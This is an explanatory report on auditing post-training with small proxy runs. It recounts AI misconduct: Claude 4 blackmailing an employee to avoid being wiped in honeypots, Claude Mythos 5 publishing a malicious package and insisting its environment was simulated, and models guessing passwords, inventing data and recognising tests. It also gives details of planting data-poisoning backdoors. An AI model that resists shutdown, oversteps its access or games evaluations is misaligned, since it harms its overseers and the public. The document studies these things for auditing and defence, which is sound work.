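# Small proxy training runs as a way to audit the post-training of frontier AI models

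## What a proxy training run is and why auditors use one

A proxy training run is a cheap rerun of part of a language model's training that stands in for the full-size run, called the target run. It may use a smaller model, less data, fewer steps or a simpler training method. Auditors, inside or outside the company that built the model, use proxy runs to find out which data, prompts or rewards produced a behaviour they have observed, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. They need a substitute because the target run costs too much to repeat. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do the computing), as König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, and at that scale developers can train only once.

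The audits described here concern post-training, meaning all the training that follows once a model has learned to predict text.

### The stages of post-training

A language model begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Given a question, it continues the text and may not answer. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, gives the usual order of the stages.

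In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. The second stage, preference tuning, uses pairs of responses in which one is labelled better. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer. They then optimise the language model against the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method that takes less compute, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer, and training reinforces the attempts that pass.

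Pipelines in practice are more complicated. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model for personal devices that went through another stage between SFT and reinforcement learning, in which it wrote responses and a teacher model supplied a target for every token. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes a general move from simple instruction tuning to multi-stage systems of this sort. Production teams also keep revising their preference data and reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so they rarely go through the sequence just once.

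Much of the data in these stages now comes from other models. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI and its partners published the data and intermediate versions of the model from every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe an SFT set of about 2.3 million examples for the version that reasons step by step. Many of the responses were written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, models from two other companies. Developers use models for this work because they can produce so many responses. For some coding problems, the team had QwQ-32B make up to 16 attempts per problem and discarded those that failed automatic tests, which nobody could do at that scale with human programmers.

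In their preference data, a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response and a much weaker one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response, so no judge had to compare them. The team had found that training their model to imitate more of Qwen3-32B's reasoning made it worse, but training it on the contrast between good and poor responses still improved it. Closed developers also use data written by other models. Anthropic's system card for the 2026 models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data. A model trained on another model's responses can pick up that model's habits, which can be hard to spot by reading the responses.

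### The counterfactual question

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced one such habit in Olmo-3-7B, a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answer in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to an angry demand for a correction. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. Reinforcement learning did not change the rate.

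Comparing saved versions of the model in this way identifies only the stage responsible. The DPO stage combined a set of prompts, responses from several teacher models, a rule for labelling them and a training objective, any of which might be the cause. Reading the data did not identify the cause either. Among some 260,000 examples, Blank and colleagues found 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none of the 11 preferred responses gave way to a user who was wrong.

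An auditor wants to know whether a behaviour would exist if the developers had left out particular data, a prompt set or a reward. The auditor cannot find this out from the finished model alone, because it shows only the outcome of the choices its developers made. Seeing the outcome of different choices requires another training run. Models from other companies are poor substitutes for that run because they differ in many respects at once.

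So Blank and colleagues trained a student model on the part of the preference data in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. The resulting model caved in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the weaker model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below the rate before DPO. Qwen3-32B itself caves in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and training passed this difference on to the student. In 15 further runs with other pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates correlated strongly with the student's rate (R² = 0.76).

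### The treatment effect and four kinds of validity

König and colleagues give the counterfactual question an exact form. They define the effect of a change to a training recipe as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(no change) | ψ]

The recipe, ψ, is everything the developer controls in a run. In the example, it is DPO training of the Olmo-3-7B model after SFT, using the Qwen pairs with their original labels. The treatment, a, is the change under study, here swapping the labels. The outcome, y, is the share of correct answers the model abandons, written y(a) after training with the change and y(no change) after training without it. E is the expected value, or the average over many repeated runs, which is needed because two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance. The effect, τ, is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. With the figures above, it is 0.6%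 minus 35%, or about −34 percentage points.

In this notation, an effect is specific to a recipe and to a particular change in it. The same swap might have a larger or smaller effect on another starting model, and swapping the labels is a different treatment from removing the Qwen pairs altogether. When Blank and colleagues removed those pairs and trained on the other large portion of the preference data, for which GPT-4.1 had picked the better responses, the model still became more sycophantic, though by less than half as much as with the full dataset. A finding that the preference data caused the sycophancy is therefore incomplete until the auditor states what alternative the data was compared with.

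Ideally an auditor would train many full-size models with the change and many without, and compare the averages. Every affordable design only approximates that experiment. König and colleagues group the ways an approximation can fail under four kinds of validity borrowed from social science methodology.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given how few runs there are and how noisy the scores? | Ettinger and colleagues found that scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, vary between repeated tests with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A one-point gap between two models therefore means little. |
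| Internal | Did the change cause the difference? | Newer model families need less computing to reach a given test score. Their designs are newer, but their training data also resemble the tests more closely, so the design may not deserve the credit. |
| External | Does the effect hold in the recipe that matters? | The best learning rate (the size of each training update) usually falls as models grow, so the best setting for a small model can be wrong for a large one. |
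| Construct | Did the experiment change and measure what the question was about? | Privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on the same text several times to imitate pretraining, in which a model sees most text once. Repetition aids memorisation, so they overestimate how much private text leaks. |

A proxy run keeps the controlled comparison between two runs, which protects internal validity. It puts another kind of validity at risk, and which kind depends on what the auditor shrinks.

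### Proxy runs and gradient-based attribution

A proxy run estimates the effect under a cheaper recipe, ψ′, in the hope that it matches the effect under ψ. Whether a run counts as a proxy depends on the target. The label-swapping runs were full-size experiments on Olmo-3-7B, but they would be proxy runs for a model of 32 billion parameters. Blank and colleagues warn that their explanation may not fully account for sycophancy in larger models.

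Developers already use small training runs to build models. Ettinger and colleagues worked out their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter version. To choose the SFT data, they trained one model on a base set of 100,000 examples and others on the same set plus up to 100,000 examples, each from one additional source. Adding one collection of instruction-following prompts raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, from 35.7 to 70.4. An audit uses the same method to study a different outcome. For example, in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reran a reduced post-training pipeline on a smaller model to investigate why Claude 4 had resorted to blackmail in tests.

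An auditor who starts from the finished base model and reruns only post-training already saves a lot of training time. The first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million, and post-training accounted for about nine of those days.

Another family of methods avoids retraining. *Concept Influence* (2026) divides training data attribution, which links behaviours to the examples behind them, into methods that retrain on subsets of the data and methods that use gradients to estimate the result of retraining. (A gradient gives the direction in which small changes to a model's parameters would most increase some quantity.) Both kinds of method aim to measure what *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes as the counterfactual effect of removing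 an example. Measuring this effect exactly would take a new training run for every example.

Most gradient-based methods descend from the influence function. The auditor chooses a score f for the behaviour, such as the average log-probability the model gives to responses that display it, and computes for each training example z:

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters. The last term is the gradient of the training loss on z, which describes how training on z pushes the parameters. H is the curvature of the loss over the whole dataset. Its inverse converts that push into the resulting shift in the parameters, and the first gradient converts the shift into a change in the behaviour. A positive score means that giving z slightly more weight in training should strengthen the behaviour. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate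 it, often with a method called EK-FAC. An auditor with the finished model and its training data can then rank the examples by score without training another model.

The formula describes an infinitesimal change in the weight of one example, but auditors want to know what happens when thousands are removed. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, checked such predictions by retraining four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They scored the SFT examples for their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, then deleted or doubled the weight of the 2.5% at either end of the ranking. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting the responses in the same examples did change the behaviour, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The ranking had found examples that could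 be used to influence the model, but it had not predicted the effect of deleting them.

Attribution methods are also less accurate when many documents teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, a gradient-based method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it placed fewer than a tenth of them in its top 50. EK-FAC fell less, from 70% to 45%. The errors came partly from averaging over whole documents when only a few words carried the fact, and partly from using a standard loss that yields almost no gradient for words the model already predicts with confidence. Correcting both problems raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72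 percentage points across several methods.

The Olmo case is harder because the sycophancy may not come from any particular examples. Blank and colleagues tried a related technique that compares a model's internal activity before and after DPO, without gradients, and flags training pairs that point in the direction of the change. In earlier work on a different behaviour, removing the 30,000 pairs it ranked highest eliminated 63% of the problem. In the Olmo case, removing 60,000 had no useful effect. A random sample of about 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full level of sycophancy, so the signal was spread throughout the dataset. Swapping the labels on all the pairs revealed it immediately.

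Auditors can use gradient scores to search for suspects. The scores come from the target model itself, identify individual examples, and can turn up suspects nobody had thought of. König and colleagues caution that the assumptions behind influence functions hold for simple models such as linear regression but fail for frontier models, so a high score is a reason to run an experiment and a poor substitute for one. A proxy run tests a suspected ingredient as a whole, whether that ingredient is a dataset, a reward, or the order of the stages. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training material, so changing the reward changes the responses it learns from later, and there is no fixed list of examples to score.

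The drawback is that a proxy run measures the effect in a different training recipe from the one being audited. Small runs cannot by themselves establish that their results carry over, as König and colleagues stress, so someone has to train at a larger size to check. The rest of the audit therefore has to establish whether the finding holds at full size, and how many runs and how much compute it takes to produce an answer that others have reason to believe.

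## Stating what the run should show: the Claude 4 blackmail investigation

A proxy run helps an auditor only if rival explanations predict different results from it. The auditor starts with a vague suspicion that something in post-training taught the model to misbehave. Before training a proxy, the auditor has to turn that suspicion into rival hypotheses and work out what each one predicts. Anthropic's investigation of blackmail by its Claude 4 models shows why this step matters, because its runs tested some of the hypotheses much better than others.

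The blackmail occurred in honeypots, fictional scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model handles a company's email, learns that an employee named Kyle is about to have the model wiped, and finds evidence that Kyle is having an affair. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials. Its researchers did not know at first where the behaviour came from.

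### Three explanations and what they predict

Anthropic considered three explanations for the blackmail. The first was that the data and rewards meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless were accidentally encouraging blackmail. The second was that training on other tasks, such as coding, had taught the model habits that generalised badly. The third was that alignment training had not covered enough situations. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chat conversations in which the model used no tools, so it may never have learned how to behave as an autonomous agent and may have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves.

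A shorter version of the post combines the first two explanations into one, misaligned rewards in post-training. It is more useful for an auditor to separate them, because testing each one requires a different run. Anthropic did not publish a list of predictions, but the hypotheses imply roughly the following.

| Explanation | Alignment training alone | Adding capability training | Teaching the model better expectations of AI before post-training |
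|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty alignment training | Blackmail rises during the run | Little further change | Alignment training wears the benefit away |
| Capability spillover | Blackmail stays low or falls | Blackmail rises | Capability training wears the benefit away |
| Coverage gap | Blackmail starts high and falls only a little | Little further change | Blackmail falls and stays lower |

### What the smaller runs showed

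To test where the behaviour came from, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training pipeline, focused on alignment data, on a smaller, Haiku-class model. The misalignment rate fell slightly and levelled off early in training. If alignment training had been teaching blackmail, the rate should have risen. The early plateau also suggests that more of the same data would not have helped, which is consistent with the data not covering this kind of situation. But the result does not rule out a milder version of the faulty-training hypothesis, in which a few harmful rewards counteract many good ones. That could also produce a small fall and then a plateau, and distinguishing the two explanations would require runs that leave out parts of the alignment data.

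Other experiments looked at what the model had kept from pretraining. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved far more often when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude. Alignment training seems to have tied good behaviour to the Claude character, which the model partly drops when it treats the prompt as a story about another AI.

They then tried to change the expectations themselves through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a base model on documents written by another model in the style of pretraining text. They trained the treatment model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it and a control model the same SFT on general chat transcripts. The stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots, yet the treatment model misbehaved much less than the control. When they used a larger set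 that included documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave), the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling as they increased the training set to 350 million tokens.

Would further training undo the improvement? Anthropic prepared four snapshots of a Haiku-class model:

- a baseline with only SFT on general chat and agent transcripts, mostly harmless tasks such as maths and coding
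- a model trained on the constitution documents, then given the same SFT as the baseline
- a model trained on the constitution documents, then given SFT on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour
- a model trained on the constitution documents, then given SFT on answers to questions about its values and beliefs

The researchers then trained all four with reinforcement learning on environments that target harmlessness, which they chose as the most likely to reduce misalignment. (An environment is a set of tasks and a way to score the model's attempts.) The snapshots that started out better aligned remained so, and the baseline improved too. Anthropic concluded that the coverage gap was largely responsible for the blackmail, and that neither alignment training nor capability training was the source.

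The team also tested more directly whether a lack of agent-like training data was part of the problem. If it was, adding even superficially agent-like data should help. Starting from Sonnet 4's base model, they compared reinforcement learning on ordinary chat environments with reinforcement learning on a mixture that included versions with tool definitions and more varied system prompts. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering it. Scores on the honeypots still improved faster with the augmented environments, by a small but significant margin.

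### A prediction that failed

The study's best-known numbers come from attempts to fix the behaviour. They are averages over three honeypots (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) in Sonnet 4, so they aren't comparable with the 65% and 19% above, which measure blackmail alone in differently trained models.

The simplest form of the coverage-gap hypothesis is that the model had never seen the right way to act in such a situation. If so, training it on thousands of examples should solve the problem. Anthropic generated scenarios resembling the honeypots, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

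The team then generated new responses under an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and transparency, and removed the instruction before training. The actions in the transcripts were as innocent as before, but the responses now gave reasons for them. Training on this version reduced misalignment to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

A dataset about one twenty-eighth the size, with 3 million tokens, did equally well. Its examples show a user facing an ethical dilemma and the model giving advice, so they don't look much like the tests. Much of the dataset's effect depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

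The researchers revised their hypothesis after these results. The alignment data lacked reasoning that the model could apply elsewhere, and examples of correct behaviour alone supplied little of it. The researchers could learn this from the weak result because the simple version of their hypothesis had implied a strong one.

The study also shows why the outcome measure needs to be chosen as carefully as the treatment. Training on imitation honeypots lowered the honeypot scores without improving results on a separate automated alignment assessment. Anthropic used the imitation honeypots to train two released models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An auditor who had measured only blackmail would have wrongly concluded that the training improved the model's behavior in general.

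### How well the runs exclude capability training

Anthropic makes a reasonably good case that faulty alignment training did not cause the blackmail. Its case against capability spillover is weaker, because the scaled-down pipeline concentrated on alignment data and the reinforcement learning on the four snapshots used only harmlessness environments. Both experiments would have had the same results if coding or computer-use tasks had taught Claude 4 to blackmail.

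The models used as the starting point for the document experiments provide better evidence against spillover. They had gone through pretraining and a little SFT, but no reinforcement learning. They already blackmailed in more than 60% of trials, so capability training by reinforcement learning does not seem necessary for the behaviour. However, the SFT transcripts came from a production reinforcement learning run, so the model that wrote them may already have had some capability training and could have passed on its effects, much as Olmo 3's teacher models passed on sycophancy.

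A high starting rate also doesn't show that capability training added nothing later. Anthropic has found that cheating learned in flawed environments can generalise to serious misalignment, a finding it cites in its September report on a different problem, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A direct test would continue training one snapshot twice, once with the capability environments and once without, and compare the blackmail rates. Anthropic describes comparisons of this kind as a standard part of how it now investigates such problems. If the rate were higher with the environments, the auditor could then replace the rollouts from one environment at a time to locate the cause.

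A related objection is that a successful remedy does not identify the cause. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical essay, disputes the company's public statement that the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. (Hyperstition here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about.) In the discussion below the essay, its author offers two other explanations. The model might have been imitating the many human blackmailers in its pretraining data, prompted by a contrived plot, or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could have outweighed the original cause.

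A commenter replies that the story experiment is still evidence about the cause, since it shows that expectations formed before post-training affect behaviour after it. This is right, and the effect of changing the AI's name also supports it. But this evidence supports the broad claim that pretraining matters, while the company's statement was about one particular kind of text. Testing that statement would require removing such text from pretraining and training again, because rerunning post-training alone can't test it.

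Anthropic also acknowledges that it has no systematic evidence about how its methods scale. It ran the experiments mainly on Haiku-class and Sonnet-class models, while the 96% blackmail rate came from the larger Opus 4, and some kinds of misbehaviour change with model size. The company has applied the techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements. But those models also received other changes to their data, environments and rewards, so the improvements cannot be attributed to any one change.

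There is also some doubt about the outcome measure, because a model can recognise that a scenario is a test even if it has never read about it. The researchers chose base models whose pretraining ended before the blackmail scenario became public, which rules out only prior exposure. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), reports that the model often wrote that it was being tested in all three families of scenarios, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real extreme situations. An audit that relies on such tests should check whether the treatment changed the model's behaviour or only its ability to recognise a test.

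### When training logs are enough

Some causes can be found without training another model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Usage data later showed that the habit was concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

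The investigators then used the reinforcement learning records to compare how the reward signals had scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs from the same task without those words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. This comes close to observing the cause directly, because training optimises the reward and the comparison holds the task fixed.

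The records were less conclusive about how the habit had spread to other users. Mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI inferred that the style had transferred, possibly helped by a feedback loop in which model outputs containing the words became SFT data for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many such examples. The account is plausible, but OpenAI reported no run without the Nerdy reward, so nobody knows how much of the wider habit would have appeared anyway. This hardly mattered for OpenAI's purposes, because it could easily retire the personality, remove the reward and filter the data, and if its account was partly wrong, the models would only have mentioned goblins a little more often.

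Anthropic had less success with a more serious problem. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Its prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The model kept insisting that its surroundings were simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Anthropic tried to find out where in training this behavior came from.

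Anthropic's existing tests were of little help. Before release, the company had rated Mythos 5's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The investigators therefore built a new measure. They ran 12 scenarios five times each, and a grading model scored the severity of biased reasoning from 1 to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most earlier models back to Claude 4 scored somewhat higher, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored below 2.

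Anthropic also used models to search the reinforcement learning records. The models flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, but found nothing as severe as the PyPI incident. Because the rate did not rise, Anthropic concluded that the environments were probably not rewarding the behaviour directly. However, the rate could also fall if some environments rewarded the behaviour but others discouraged it more strongly.

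The search found one possible cause. In some computer-use tasks, flaws made the intended solution unavailable, and the model sometimes guessed passwords or invented data, reasoning that the website was only a simulation, which was true in training. These episodes made up about 0.025% of the total. The logs are not enough to determine whether so few episodes could have shaped the model's behaviour elsewhere, but this could be tested with a training run that leaves those tasks out.

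Anthropic did have full-size comparisons for another suspected cause, the lack of environments that reward a model for respecting boundaries. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early versions of these environments and one without. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. But that version also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the missing environments. After the incident, the researchers went back to a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning and continued training with a broader set of alignment environments. Biased reasoning averaged about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the new branch.

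Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake that probably contributed to the problem, though it found no single root cause. The new branch is good evidence that more alignment training reduces biased reasoning. It is weaker evidence of where that reasoning came from, for the same reason that the stories about good AIs did not establish where the blackmail came from. The comparison also appears to use one training run per condition. Running the 12 scenarios repeatedly shows how reliably the researchers measured each model, but not how much the results would change if they repeated the training with the same recipe.

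The lower scores of newer models are harder still to interpret, since their training differed in many ways and they may recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audits linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes a dispute about a separate incident, in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being tested.

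Logs worked well for OpenAI because the goblins were easy to count, appeared often during training and had a recorded reward attached. An auditor with a case like that should read the logs first and may not need a proxy run, particularly if the problem is easy to fix. The blackmail had none of these features, and the leading explanation was that something was missing from training, which logs would not show. Proxy runs are worth doing in such cases, and also when several ingredients changed together or a developer needs to know how much of a behaviour would remain after removing something valuable.

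### Writing the prediction down before training

Once a team has seen its results, it can easily decide that its favoured explanation predicted them. For example, it could interpret a slight fall and a plateau as success or failure of the alignment data, depending on what it had hoped for. Researchers in other fields guard against this by preregistration, a practice that began with clinical trials. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes how they record their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a time-stamped public platform before the experiment, follow the plan as closely as they can, and report any departures. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) adapts the forms to language research and includes fields for key assumptions as well as hypotheses. A developer that cannot publish its plans could give them to someone outside the training team before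 the run.

Training experiments need this discipline because they involve so many choices. In a proxy run, these include the learning rate, the model size and the checkpoint at which the team measures the outcome. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) warns that a large enough search over settings is almost certain to produce false positives, and proposes that researchers state in advance which settings they will consider or how they will select them.

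*The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (2019) supplies a useful opening for the prediction: "If the hypothesis is right, then I should expect to observe..." An auditor should complete that sentence for each rival hypothesis. If two hypotheses predict the same result, the run cannot distinguish between them and needs a different design. For example, capability spillover and the coverage gap would have predicted the same result for Anthropic's run on harmlessness environments.

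The template below uses the untested part of the blackmail case as its example. The 10-point threshold is illustrative, and in practice it should be the smallest effect that would change what the developer does.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The ingredient, the behaviour and the target run | Capability environments raised the blackmail rate of Claude 4. |
| Rival | The best explanation that does without the claim | The rate was already high before reinforcement learning, and capability environments did not change it. |
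| Treatment and control | The one difference between the runs, and what stays fixed | Both runs start from the same snapshot and use the same harmlessness environments. Only the treatment adds capability environments. |
| Outcome | The test, the scoring rule and the time of measurement, plus a test unlike the training data | Blackmail rate at the end of training, and the score on a separate alignment assessment. |
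| Predictions | What each explanation leads one to expect | Claim: the treatment's blackmail rate is at least 10 points higher. Rival: the rates are about equal. |
| Refuting result | The finding that would make the team drop the claim | The 95% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly below 10 points. |
| Inconclusive result | The finding that would settle nothing | The interval includes both 0 and 10 points. |
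| Permitted choices | Settings the team may vary, the number of runs and the rule for stopping | Two named learning rates, a fixed number of seeds for each, and no extra runs after seeing the results. |
| Reach | The models the result covers without further evidence | Haiku-class models, until a full-size check run confirms it. |

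## Choosing what to make smaller

After writing down a prediction, an auditor decides how to make the runs small enough to carry out. The table below lists six common ways to save compute. Auditors often combine them, as Anthropic did when it investigated the blackmail with a smaller model and only part of its post-training data.

König and colleagues classify ways of saving compute by the kind of validity they threaten. Training a model that needs less compute mainly threatens external validity, while replacing the change under study with one that needs less compute threatens construct validity. The same reasoning underlies the table's entries on using SFT in place of reinforcement learning (RL) and on low-rank adapters, which are small matrices that the auditor adds to the model and trains while keeping the model's own parameters fixed.

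| Saving | What it saves | What it assumes | Validity most at risk | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller model | Compute on every token | The effect is the same at full size or changes predictably | External | Treatment and control both score near zero, or the effect differs between two small sizes |
| A sample of the data | Training steps | The sample keeps enough of the examples that matter | External, and construct if the suspect examples drop out | Results change from one random sample to the next |
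| Fewer training steps | Compute, in proportion to the steps cut | The effect appears early and does not fade | External | The gap between treatment and control is still changing when the run ends |
| SFT in place of RL | Generating and scoring rollouts | Imitating rollouts teaches the same thing as earning rewards for them | Construct | The effect depends on which model wrote the examples |
| Low-rank adapters in place of full training | Memory, and so chips | A restricted update learns the behaviour as readily as a full one | External | The effect changes with the size or learning rate of the adapter |
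| Further training of the finished model in place of a rerun from the base model | All the earlier stages | The order of training does not matter | Construct | The effect shrinks when the same data comes earlier or appears only once |

### Smaller models

König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They also cite failures, often where something besides size had changed. Several scaling laws held only while the mixture of pretraining data stayed the same, and in one study researchers could no longer use small models to identify the best dataset once other training settings changed. An auditor who shrinks the model should therefore keep everything else as close to the target run as possible.

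A small model may also be unable to show the behaviour at all. A model too weak to follow the plot of Anthropic's blackmail scenario would score zero with or without the suspect data, and the auditor could mistake this for evidence that the data was harmless. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a partial remedy used by capability researchers, who give small models extra information so that a test they would otherwise fail still shows a trend. An auditor could simplify the scenario in a similar way, but would then measure a slightly different behaviour.

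### How many suspect examples survive sampling

Suppose that an SFT dataset has 1,000,000 examples and that 300 of them cause a behaviour. The auditor does not know which ones, and trains the proxy on a random 1% of the data. Each of the 300 has a 1 in 100 chance of being in the sample, so the sample contains 3 of them on average. The chance that it contains none is

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The chance that it contains at most one is about 20%.

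The 5% figure makes sampling look safer than it is, because three examples may well be too few to teach the behaviour. The behaviour would then not appear in the run, and the auditor might wrongly clear the dataset. Drawing more samples would not help, since each would contain about three suspect examples and the auditor needs to know the effect of training on all 300 together.

If the behaviour takes at least m examples to appear, the auditor has to keep somewhat more than m/300 of the data. For m = 90, a random sample must contain about 35% of the dataset to have a 95% chance of including at least 90 of the 300 relevant examples.

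Random sampling works much better when the cause is spread throughout the data, as it was with Olmo 3's sycophancy.

### Number or share

A random 1% sample cuts the number of suspect examples from 300 to 3, but their share of the data stays at 0.03%. Whether the proxy run is still informative depends on whether the number or the share drives the behaviour.

The best evidence that the number of examples can matter more than their share of the training data comes from research on data poisoning. In these attacks, someone plants training examples to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents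 in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, and this roughly twentyfold difference in share had little effect.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted a nearly flat curve, in which the required number grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for an attack that makes a model reveal its training data. With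 100 planted examples, the attack extracted near-verbatim text at about the same rate from models fine-tuned on 2,500 and on 10,000 examples.

The required number of examples depends on the learning rate, however. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the number needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate by a factor of 16. A proxy run with a different learning rate from the target run could therefore miss an effect even if it included every suspect example.

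Other outcomes depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text when some of its pretraining data is corrupted. The damage approximately follows

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text), ε is the share of corrupted tokens, and C and a are fitted constants. Both constants drift with model size and over the course of training, so even here a small, short run gives only a rough guide to a large one.

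Memorisation also depends on more than the number of sensitive texts in the corpus. *Hubble* (2025) planted the same set of sensitive texts in a corpus of 100 billion tokens and in one of 500 billion, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each. The model trained on the larger corpus memorised less.

The difference probably arises because clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to overwrite what the model has learned about that trigger. Clean data can more easily overwrite changes to general text quality, because every clean example affects it.

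### When to keep all the suspect data

An auditor who has a list of suspects can keep all of them and thin only the rest of the data. In the example above, the choices are:

| Dataset | Total examples | Suspect examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.03% |
| Random 1% | 10,000 | 3 on average | 0.03% |
| All suspects and 1% of the rest | 10,297 | 300 | 2.9% |

A smaller dataset can't preserve both the number of suspect examples and their share of the data, because together these determine the dataset's size. Keeping all the suspect examples makes sense when the behaviour probably depends on their number and a random sample would leave too few to produce it. This is most likely for narrow behaviours that appear only in a particular context, such as backdoors. If the behaviour depends on the share, a random sample is better, because keeping all the suspect examples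 would raise their share almost a hundredfold.

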